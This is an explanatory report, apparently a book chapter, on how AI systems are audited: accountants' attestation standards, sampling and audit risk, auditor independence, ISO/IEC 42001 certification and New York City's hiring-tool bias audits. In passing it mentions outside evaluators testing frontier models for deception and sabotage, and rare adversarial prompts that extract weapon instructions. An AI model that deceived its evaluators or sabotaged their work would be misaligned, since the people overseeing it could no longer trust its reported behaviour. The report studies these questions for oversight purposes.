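In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes attestation standards for work of this kind. An "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" gives limited assurance. The AICPA also has a standard for direct examinations, in which the accountant measures the subject. The American standards are broadly equivalent to ISAE 3000, but "attestation" is a broader term than "assurance" because it includes agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant gives no conclusion. A buyer told that a vendor's AI system went through an "attestation engagement"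 should therefore ask which type it was.

In the US, "generally accepted auditing standards" (GAAS) refers more narrowly to standards for audits of financial statements. The AICPA writes them for audits of private companies, while the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies.

| Work | International standards | US standards |
|---|---|---|
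| Audit of financial statements | International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) | GAAS for private companies; PCAOB standards for listed companies |
| Assurance on another subject, such as an AI system | ISAE 3000 | AICPA attestation standards: examination or review |
| Agreed-upon procedures, with no conclusion | A separate standard on related services | AICPA attestation standards |

An accountant who checks a bank's loan model against its lending policy is not doing a GAAS audit, even if the accountant's firm audits the bank's accounts under GAAS. A law that required AI auditors to follow GAAS, without explaining how, would give them rules for auditing financial statements.

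The AICPA is revising its main attestation standards. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed Attestation Changes* (2026) attributes growing demand for attestation to non-financial reporting in areas such as sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity. The changes would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, according to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards* (2026).

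For now, accountants who examine AI often start from System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which they already sell. These reports cover the controls at a company that provides services to others, and a SOC 2 report covers areas such as security, availability and privacy. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* predicts that AI engagements will resemble these reports in some respects. A SOC 2 report could show the bank whether a model's vendor limits who can change the model, but the bank would still need other evidence about whether the model treats young applicants fairly.

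### The audit-risk formula

Auditors of financial statements often use a formula to decide how much testing they need:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a material error exists and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise without any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures fail to find it, and it is the only one of the three that the auditor directly influences.

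Suppose an auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5%, and estimates the bank's inherent risk at 0.8 and its control risk at 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125. If the auditor considers the bank's controls worthless, control risk rises to 1 and the maximum detection risk falls to 0.0625.

The auditor can turn this into a sample size. Suppose an error rate of 2% would be material, for example if staff reviewed 2% of refusals late. The chance that a random refusal was reviewed on time is then 0.98, and the chance that n random refusals were all reviewed on time is 0.98 to the power n. This falls below 0.125 when n reaches 103. So if the auditor draws 103 refusals at random and finds no late review, the detection risk is low enough. If the controls were worthless, the auditor would need 138 refusals.

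The 5% is the share of all cases in which the auditor misses a material error. On these estimates, a material error gets past the bank's controls in 40% of cases, and the auditor misses it in an eighth of those. In the other 60% there is no material error. If the auditor finds nothing in any of those, 65% of all cases end in a clean result, so the chance that a clean report is wrong is 5 out of 65, or about 7.7%, rather than 5%.

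The IAASB lists the same three components in ISAE 3000, but it doesn't multiply them. It treats risk assessment as a judgement rather than a precise measurement. The formula also assumes that the auditor can estimate control risk separately, which is difficult when the control is an AI system. If the bank uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes and both fail on the same cases, control risk for those cases is close to 1, even if the second model performs well on average.

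The sampling calculation works well for late reviews, which are fairly routine errors, but less well for AI behaviour, because AI failures often cluster. Suppose a faulty update makes the loan model fail for every applicant on 2% of days. An auditor who takes 103 applications from only ten randomly chosen days has in effect sampled ten items, and has about an 82% chance (0.98 to the power 10) of missing the fault. Sampling across the whole year fixes this, but can still miss failures that affect small groups. If the model misreads every application with foreign income, and one application in a thousand has it, a random sample of 103 has a 90% chance of containing none. The auditor would need to sample 2,079 applications to reach the same detection risk of 0.125. The model could also fail all of these applicants and stay within an overall materiality threshold of 2%.

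Adversaries create a bigger difficulty because they don't choose inputs at random. Perhaps only one in a billion possible prompts makes a chatbot give instructions for a weapon. A random sample will almost certainly miss it, but anyone who finds the prompt can use it repeatedly and share it. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor measure of the danger. An auditor has to search for such prompts and can report how hard the team searched, but can't convert a search that finds nothing into a detection risk of 0.125.

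### Five threats to independence

IESBA's code doesn't simply list banned relationships. It asks accountants to look for five types of threat to their judgement:

- **Self-interest:** a financial or other interest could influence the auditor. An audit firm might earn a third of its income from one AI developer.
- **Self-review:** the auditor would have to judge the firm's own earlier work. The firm might have designed the fairness tests that the bank now wants it to audit.
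- **Advocacy:** the auditor has promoted the client's position. A firm might have argued in court that a hiring model doesn't discriminate, and then accept an engagement to audit that model.
- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic. The lead auditor might have spent years working beside the developer's safety team.
- **Intimidation:** pressure discourages the auditor from acting objectively. A developer might threaten to cut off a firm's access to its models if the firm publishes a bad finding.

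The accountant then decides whether each threat is at an acceptable level. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022) explains that the test is what a reasonable and informed third party would think. If the threat is too great, the accountant has to address it, for example through a safeguard such as having a partner with no connection to the client review the work. Some threats can be addressed only by ending the relationship or declining the audit. Auditors also have to appear independent, so an auditor who is confident of staying objective may still have to step aside.

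An AI auditor may need the developer's models for research as well as for the audit. Accountants seldom face this problem, but these categories are broad enough to cover it. However, the firm applies the test first, and it has a reason to find a threat acceptable. The fixed limits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, such as the ban on lead auditors owning shares, leave less room for self-interested judgment.

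### Internal auditors and frontier developers

Internal auditors can't meet the same test of independence because the company they audit pays their salaries. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), their global professional association, relies on organisational independence instead. The head of internal audit reports to the board, so that managers whose work is being audited can't easily suppress a finding. Internal auditors should also have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. The IIA's standards require them to assess the company's risks at least once a year to decide what to audit, but don't set a fixed interval for auditing each area.

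Under ISAE 3000, an outside auditor may use the internal auditors' work after assessing their competence, their methods and how well their position in the company protects their objectivity. Good internal work can make an outside audit cheaper, but the outside auditor remains responsible for the conclusion.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) apply this model to developers of the most capable AI. They wrote the proposal in December 2025 for Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, partly because, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage serious risks. They found little evidence that outside assurance covered a developer's whole organisation. Most outside assurance dealt with particular model capabilities or security.

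Internal auditors could work at three levels: the model, the systems around it, and governance. An audit of the model would check, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as people discover new attacks. An audit of the surrounding systems would check, for example, whether staff respond to alarms and whether thieves could copy the weights. An audit of governance would examine who can approve or stop a release. This type of audit is the cheapest, but it can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented policies for handling incidents but left known security holes open until attackers used them in 2017.

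They favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. The executive could keep the most sensitive material inside the company and give outsiders only what a task requires. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report worked somewhat like this, since METR relied mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect all the underlying evidence. A company can also change its arrangements. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

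Gomez and colleagues think this mixed arrangement poses little risk to independence. That seems generous, because the company still chooses and pays the outsiders. The reporting line also helps only if the board will challenge the chief executive, which may be difficult in a company its founders still dominate.

In their view, annual audits suit governance and stable controls, while the riskiest areas might need quarterly audits after a serious incident. A rapid review of a new problem could take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance. Automated checks could monitor some systems continuously, but those checks would need auditing too.

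The proposal also adapts the IIA's principle of unrestricted access, since a stolen copy of a model could cause great harm. Auditors might work in a secure room or get access for a short time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models for a limited time and could inspect only a limited amount of it. Under the proposal, internal auditors should give only limited assurance if a company still withholds necessary technical evidence. This is looser than ISAE 3000, which doesn't let auditors lower the level of assurance for that reason. The proposal rests mainly on experience in banking and other industries, so it is not yet clear how well it would work at a company that releases a major model every few months.

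### Auditing AI and using AI in audits

When standard-setters for accountants discuss AI, they usually mean the software that auditors use. For example, an auditor might use AI to find odd payments in a company's accounts, which are the subject of the audit. The AI is itself the subject when an accountant checks whether a loan model is fair. Because of this distinction, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that she prefers the term "assurance over AI" to "AI audit".

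The IAASB held eight roundtables in late 2025 on AI in audit and assurance work. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) records that the 243 participants found the board's quality rules sound but wanted clearer advice on opaque or unpredictable tools. The board chose to publish guidance, which it can update faster than a standard. It had issued the first of four guides by late 2026, according to its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, and the series adds no new requirements.

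CalCPA (2026), California's society of certified public accountants, explains that the PCAOB has changed its rules on evidence and on responses to risk to cover technology-assisted analysis, but not AI specifically. PCAOB inspectors have criticised firms that used AI to flag unusual accounting entries without documenting how they calibrated the algorithm or dealt with false alarms. The PCAOB treats this missing documentation as a deficiency even if the AI's results were correct.

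Some of this work will help people who audit AI. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) raises the question of whether auditors must always understand how a tool they use reaches its output, or whether checking that the output is useful is sometimes enough. An auditor of an opaque loan model faces much the same question. But guidance on auditors' own software can't settle how fair a loan model must be. The IAASB has begun considering assurance on other specific subjects, and the latest edition of its catalog includes possible new types of engagement. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the tagging of digital financial reports as an example and doesn't mention AI.

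### Whether existing standards are enough

Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that accountants settled most questions about independence, evidence and reports long ago, and that AI specialists waste effort by reopening them. Brown writes for BABL AI, which audits algorithms and certifies auditors, and so has an interest in this market growing. The argument is still persuasive on these points, because ISAE 3000 already explains what to do when a client withholds records or an expert has a conflict of interest, while many newer AI audit designs don't specify who the auditor is.

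Brown accepts that suitable criteria for the behaviour of AI systems are mostly missing, and calls this the central problem. EU audits of large online platforms used ISAE 3000 as a benchmark and were an early sign of this problem. The big accounting firms could check the platforms' procedures, but each firm had to devise its own criteria for much of what the algorithms did.

This gap is serious because ISAE 3000 makes suitable criteria a precondition for an engagement. Without them, an accountant normally has to refuse the work, however good the independence rules are. The standard allows criteria written for a single engagement, so an accountant could audit the bank against its 90% rule today. But the bank wrote that rule, so the audit would have the same weakness as any check against a company's own policy. Supkis Cheek calls the choice of what to measure "scope negotiation".

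An auditor with a precise criterion still faces difficult decisions. Suppose the data scientist's figure of 87%, which seemed to break the 90% rule, came from 500 applicants under 30 and 500 comparable older applicants. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 97%, so the bank might be complying. With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the interval would be about 85% to 89%, and the breach would be clear. ISAE 3000 requires sufficient evidence but lets the auditor decide whether 500 applicants are enough. Brown wants guidance on such questions, and on how to treat a model that may give different answers to the same input.

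Sustainability reporting went through a similar stage. FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* reports that by 2021, 99% of the world's largest audit firms were using ISAE 3000 or national equivalents for sustainability assurance. The IAASB later wrote a separate standard for it. A general standard can therefore support a new field for years before a specialised one arrives. But sustainability auditors could often use reporting standards that other bodies had already written, while AI auditors have few comparable standards for how a model should behave.

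## Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

Certifiers already have recognised criteria for AI, but these cover how an organisation manages AI, not how well a model should perform. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which ISO (2025) defines as the connected parts of an organisation that set its AI policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. Such a system consists mostly of people, rules and records. The bank's system would include its lending policy, a list of the loan model's risks, the employees responsible for each risk, and the reports from regular tests.

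An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certifier, which ISO calls a certification body. An accreditation body checks that the certifier meets the standards that apply to certifiers.

| Who must comply | Rules | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier |
| The certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1, for certifiers of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, with additional requirements for AI | An accreditation body |
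| The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Other accreditation bodies |

UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes the last of these checks as peer evaluation. India's accreditation body, NABCB, checks certifiers using its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that reproduces most of the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006. The certifier writes beside each clause which of its procedures satisfies it, and NABCB's assessors mark "yes" or "no".

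### From application to recertification

If the bank applies for a certificate, it tells the certifier what the certificate should cover, which processes it outsources and whether a consultant helped set up its management system. The bank also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and defines the scope of the certificate. The certifier must make sure this scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

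Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the bank will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit the management system adequately without that material, the audit can't take place until the bank arranges access.

In stage one, the auditors study the design of the management system. They read the AI policy, the risk assessment and other required documents, and judge whether the bank is ready for a full audit. They report any weakness that could count against the bank later, and the certifier may postpone or cancel the next stage.

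In stage two, the auditors check whether employees do what the documents describe. They must interview people, observe work and review records. They may also test the loan model but aren't required to. They work from samples and must tell the bank that sampling leaves some uncertainty.

A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. Missing one fairness test because of a holiday would probably be minor, while running no tests for a year would probably be major. The auditors cite the requirement and their evidence but may not suggest a cause or a solution, which keeps them from judging their own advice at the next visit.

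The certifier can grant a certificate once it has accepted the bank's plan to fix any minor nonconformities, but it must first verify that any major ones have been fixed. If it can't verify this within six months of the end of stage two, it has to repeat that stage. The people who decide on the certificate must be different from those who carried out the audit.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before the recertification year, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. They review complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and the bank's internal audits, but don't have to re-examine the whole system. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, these audits take about a third as long as the initial audit. In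 the third year, the auditors assess the whole management system again.

The certifier can also audit at short notice after a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the bank persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or doesn't allow the scheduled audits. If the bank doesn't fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

Between visits, the bank must promptly tell the certifier about changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner or the departure of key staff. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not list a new version of a model among its examples. The bank could therefore replace its loan model without changing its procedures, and the certifier might not learn of it until the next visit, up to a year later.

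### Competence, time and impartiality

ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025 and, as ISO explains, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 without replacing it. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
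- recent supervised experience of auditing management systems, amounting to at least ten days or three audits.

The audit team as a whole must understand subjects like machine learning, bias and impact assessment. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system. For example, if a chatbot gave customers harmful financial advice, the auditors should be able to tell whether the company had missed the risk or had identified it but failed to apply a control.

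An audit team leader normally needs experience of audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had conducted that many when the standard came out, so audits of information security systems can count instead for up to two years after 2025. These requirements are modest compared with Chiodo's proposal that an audit team should have an expert for every role on the development team. One year of AI-related work may be enough for an auditor to follow a bank's risk assessment but not to find an error in how its data scientists measured bias.

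The rules on audit time make it harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter audits. A certifier must calculate the time under a mandatory annex and may divide it among team members, but may not reduce the total. It must add time if it needs to evaluate corrections. A January 2025 draft from ISO has headings for the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and for factors that adjust the time. The adjustments matter because headcount is a poor guide to risk, since five engineers may run a model that scores a million loan applicants.

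ISO/IEC 17021-1 already prohibits certifiers from consulting on management systems or carrying out internal audits for clients they certify. A recognised remedy after an internal audit is to wait at least two years before certifying the management system. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban on consulting for these clients to information security, data protection and risk management. For example, a certifier can't serve as a client's external data protection officer. It also can't avoid the ban on internal audits by calling one an "inspection". It may still teach public courses if it gives only generic information. Certifiers may hire individual outside auditors but may not outsource the audit to another organisation.

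These bans leave less to the auditor's judgement than the accountants' approach of identifying threats and choosing safeguards. But the bank still selects and pays the certifier. The certifier must show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality, but there is no fixed limit on how much of its income can come from one client. Ghanem and Al-Bander found that ISO/IEC 42006 covers only one of their three scales, and they suggest that certifiers could start reporting scores on all three now.

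### What a certificate establishes

Suppose the bank's management system requires a fairness test every quarter, a report to the credit committee and a written decision. The spring test shows that the model approves 54% of applicants under 30 and 72% of comparable older applicants, a ratio of 75%. The committee discusses the report, asks the data scientists to investigate and keeps the model running in the meantime.

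An auditor can confirm that the bank ran the test, that the right people saw the result and that they recorded a decision. The bank could keep its certificate on this evidence while the model continued to treat young applicants badly. The certificate would show that a competent outsider had found a working process for noticing such problems, but not that the model was fair or accurate.

The outcome could be different if the bank had made its 90% rule an objective of the management system. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the organisation has achieved the system's objectives, and in stage two they also check whether it follows its own policies. The auditors would then have to address the 75% figure. A bank that sets no number, or a very low one, avoids this problem.

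The certificate is also not evidence that the bank obeys the law. According to the NABCB checklist, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", although auditors consider whether the management system can help the client meet its legal duties. The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise product labelling, and the bank may not advertise its loan app as certified.

Readers also need to check what a certificate covers. In November 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced a certificate for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. It gives customers no assurance about other AWS AI services. On request, a certifier must normally disclose a certificate's validity, scope and standard, along with the client's name and location. The audit report goes to the client, however, and the certifier generally has to keep its contents confidential.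 An investor can therefore learn that the bank has a certificate without learning that the auditors found two major nonconformities before the certifier granted it.

### Process audits and system audits

*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in Compact, a magazine from the accounting firm KPMG, criticises ISO/IEC 42006 for not covering assurance of individual AI systems and for not yet being aligned with accountants' frameworks such as ISAE 3000 and SOC 2. Without that alignment, an investor who receives a certificate can't tell whether the audit behind it would support reasonable or limited assurance. An accountant hired to report on the loan model might use the certificate as evidence about the bank's controls, but would still have to gather evidence about the model.

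The article distinguishes qualitative tests, which examine the controls around a system, from quantitative tests, which measure its behaviour. In its example of an invented lending app, an auditor of the management system would check how the company develops and monitors the app. An auditor of the app itself would also feed it difficult loan applications, compare its answers across scenarios and calculate measures of bias. KPMG sells assurance services, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need both types of audit. Still, the example shows why the second type is necessary, since a company can have orderly management processes and a bad model.

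Supporters of process audits reply that they are repeatable and can cover many systems at once. If an audit of one model took two weeks, a single team would need 400 weeks to audit a bank's 200 models. An audit of the bank's management system can sample from all 200 and also covers the procedure the bank will use for its next model. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, adds that management systems support consistent results over time and that accreditation makes the audit process "repeatable, defensible and recognized across markets".

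This is a good argument about cost, but a repeatable process audit may miss the same bad model every time, because two certifiers could agree completely about the bank's procedures without knowing how often the model is wrong. Sartoretto, who writes for the Standards Council of Canada, the country's accreditation body, also describes the council's own pilot, which combined audits of organisations against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 with reviews of individual AI products and services. The council concluded from the pilot that the standard is deliberately general and that organisations in higher-risk areas should combine it with schemes for their sector. These would add testable criteria and sampling rules, as certification schemes for food safety and forestry already do.

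ISO allows a scheme that certifies AI products under ISO/IEC 17065 to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, so that certifiers don't repeat the same checks. A bank, for example, could have its whole management system audited and reserve detailed product audits for the models that would do the most harm if they failed.

### Accreditation and uptake by late 2026

Accreditation bodies in several countries run programmes for ISO/IEC 42001. Canada's accreditation body accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, and then began moving the certifier to the final text. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had accredited DEKRA (2025) by November 2025 and DQS (2026) by February 2026. In March 2026 BSI (2026), a British certifier, became the first to hold accreditation from all three of the American, British and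 Dutch bodies. In India, NABCB (2026) issued criteria in January that require certifiers to comply with both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006.

Large companies and public bodies now hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, and Saudi Arabia's standards organisation obtained a certificate in March 2026, according to BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026). The worldwide total is harder to establish. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, but doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001.

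Certifiers without accreditation can also sell certificates. MHM's Jose Costa told Sartoretto that nobody independently checks the competence or impartiality of these cheap, unaccredited certifiers. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports similar concerns about a "wild west" of unchecked audits. MHM and BSI both sell accredited certificates and would gain if buyers rejected unaccredited ones, but the concern is reasonable because an unaccredited certificate may look much the same.

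### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A company's contract with an accredited certifier obliges it to give auditors access, report relevant changes and avoid misleading claims about its certificate. The company can leave the scheme and give up its certificate, but this becomes expensive if its customers insist on one.

Public buyers can require a certificate in a tender, and a law can give a standard legal weight without making it compulsory, as the EU does with harmonised standards. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has managed international recognition between accreditation bodies since 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) offers a model clause for regulations and procurement documents. The clause limits acceptance to certificates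 from certifiers whose accreditation body has signed the international recognition arrangement and whose accreditation covers "the relevant standard and scope".

Accreditation bodies such as NABCB require certifiers to follow ISO/IEC 42006, so a hospital that used this clause to buy diagnostic software could make the standard relevant to its suppliers' certifiers without mentioning it. But "scope" in the clause refers to what the certifier may certify. The hospital would also have to require the supplier's certificate to cover the diagnostic software, or a supplier could submit one that covers only its customer-service chatbot.

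## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without anyone measuring what its models do. New York City has a law that requires a measurement but has almost no requirements for management. Under *Local Law 144* (New York City Council, 2021), an employer may not use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for different effects on people of different sexes and races. The law calls this test a bias audit. New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require one for commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

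The Council left most of the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The department published two drafts and held two public hearings before issuing its final rule in April 2023, and it began enforcement that July.

### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this definition to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that someone reached by other means.

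Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties. An employer needs an audit if it gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and an interview and a written test 30% each, but not if it gives the score 30% and the interview and test 35% each.

The law applies to screening at any stage and to remote jobs attached to an office in the city. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer needs no audit for software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. The law would therefore not require an audit of a tool that invited mostly men.

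New York City's law places duties only on employers and employment agencies, even though most of them rent their tools from vendors. EU law also places duties on the companies that provide high-risk recruitment systems.

### The auditor, the published summary and the penalties

An independent auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The rule excludes anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also excludes anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor, or has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either.

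These bans cover self-review and part of self-interest, two of the five threats to independence that accountants recognize. They don't include a cooling-off period, so a statistician who left the vendor last month after working on a different product could audit the tool. They also don't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The vendor may arrange the audit and coordinate data collection. DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and the law doesn't require them to be accredited.

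Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the results and number of applicants for each group. It must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and say which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the DCWP rule doesn't require the employer to offer one.

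The fine for a first violation is up to $500, and later ones carry fines of $500 to $1,500 each. Each day an employer uses a tool unlawfully counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to give notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for 365 days. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, so an employer that expects bad results has a financial reason not to commission an audit.

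### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates:

selection rate = people selected in a category / all applicants in that category

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. Men are the most selected category, so their impact ratio is 1.00, and the ratio for women is 30% / 40% = 0.75.

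The auditor repeats this calculation for racial and ethnic categories and for combinations of sex and race. The combinations can reveal disparities that don't appear in the sex categories alone. In an example in the DCWP rule, men as a whole have a ratio of 1.00, but Black men have a ratio of 0.81 because the tool selects 42% of them, compared with 52% of white men.

Some tools give each applicant a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates:

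scoring rate = people in a category who score above the median / all people in that category

The impact ratio is then the category's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate. In another example in the rule, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". About 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82.

With the median, the auditor doesn't need to know the employer's cut-off, but few employers interview half of their applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

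Another problem is that a single selection can change a small category's ratio substantially. In the first example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the number of applicants and their selection or scoring rate.

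### No pass mark

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.75, or even 0.25, can publish the result and keep using the tool. DCWP confirms that the law requires no action in response to the results, but notes that federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

Readers often compare the ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The city designed its calculation to be consistent with the same section of those guidelines. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, investigators presume that the procedure may be discriminatory and look further. The women's ratio of 0.75 in the worked example is below this threshold. Wright and colleagues describe the rule as a rule of thumb rather than a law, but so familiar that employers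 and developers aim to meet it.

The ratio of 0.75 is also uncertain. With 200 men and 150 women, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.01. This barely includes 1, so the gap could be due to chance. The city doesn't require auditors to publish an interval. Its rule refers to a "statistically significant" audit, but DCWP has not defined that term.

Because there is no pass mark, the auditor has no criteria for reaching a conclusion. A minimal bias audit is therefore an evaluation, much like accountants' agreed-upon procedures.

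### What the calculation leaves out

The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, the categories that large employers report to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). It doesn't have to cover age or disability. A timed online test could mark down every applicant who uses a screen reader, and the ratios might not change. Wright and colleagues note that the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York bias audit would not have checked for age bias.

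The calculation also does not measure validity, which is whether the tool predicts how well someone will do the job. Software that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample, even though it would be useless. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might be measuring a skill that the job needs. An employer would want to know whether it does before replacing the tool, and a court might ask too.

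Data from other employers can hide a difference. An employer may rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. Suppose a retailer and a law firm pool their data:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 48 of 80 (60%) | 54 of 120 (45%) | 0.75 |
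| Law firm | 24 of 120 (20%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Combined | 72 of 200 (36%) | 66 of 200 (33%) | 0.92 |

Each employer's ratio falls below four-fifths, but the combined ratio is well above it. This happens because more women apply to the retailer, which selects a larger share of its applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing between combined ratios and ratios for individual positions. The city's example appears to merge data from several employers in this way.

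The calculation also excludes people whose sex or race is unknown. In that example, they number 250, or about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. Auditors must report the number but may not use software to guess the missing information. The ban avoids the errors that come with guessing someone's race from their name, but the result can still mislead if people who decline to answer fare differently from the rest.

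*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists data requirements, demographic coverage and metrics among the law's problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which has built software to automate these audits.

### What a general audit method would have added

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may do more than the minimum, but an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for the extra work.

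An accountant working under ISAE 3000 would consider whether the employer's data was complete. If an employer left out a job for which the tool had rejected almost every woman, the auditor could calculate every ratio correctly and still mislead readers. To check for such gaps, the accountant could, for example, draw a sample of applications from the employer's inbox and trace each one to the dataset.

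In the internal audit process that Raji and colleagues proposed, auditors would start even earlier, by asking whom the tool could harm, which should bring up disability and age. With access to the tool, an auditor could also submit the same CV under different names, or with and without a two-year employment gap, and see whether the score changed. These tests could help explain a low ratio, whereas the city's calculation only shows it. To check validity, the auditor could compare applicants' scores with their later performance at work.

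Most of these tests need the vendor's cooperation. Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data, and the city's rule gives the auditor no right to demand that access.

A general method would also cover changes to the tool. Brundage and colleagues would let an audit's conclusion lapse if the system changed materially. New York lets employers rely on an audit for one year and has no separate rule for updates. A vendor could therefore retrain its model the day after an audit, and the employer could apparently keep relying on the old results for almost a year.

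### How many employers publish audits

Within about five months of the start of enforcement, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures show how many employers visibly complied, but not how many broke the law. An employer in the other 95% might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might have hidden a bad result. It might also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the employer has complied.

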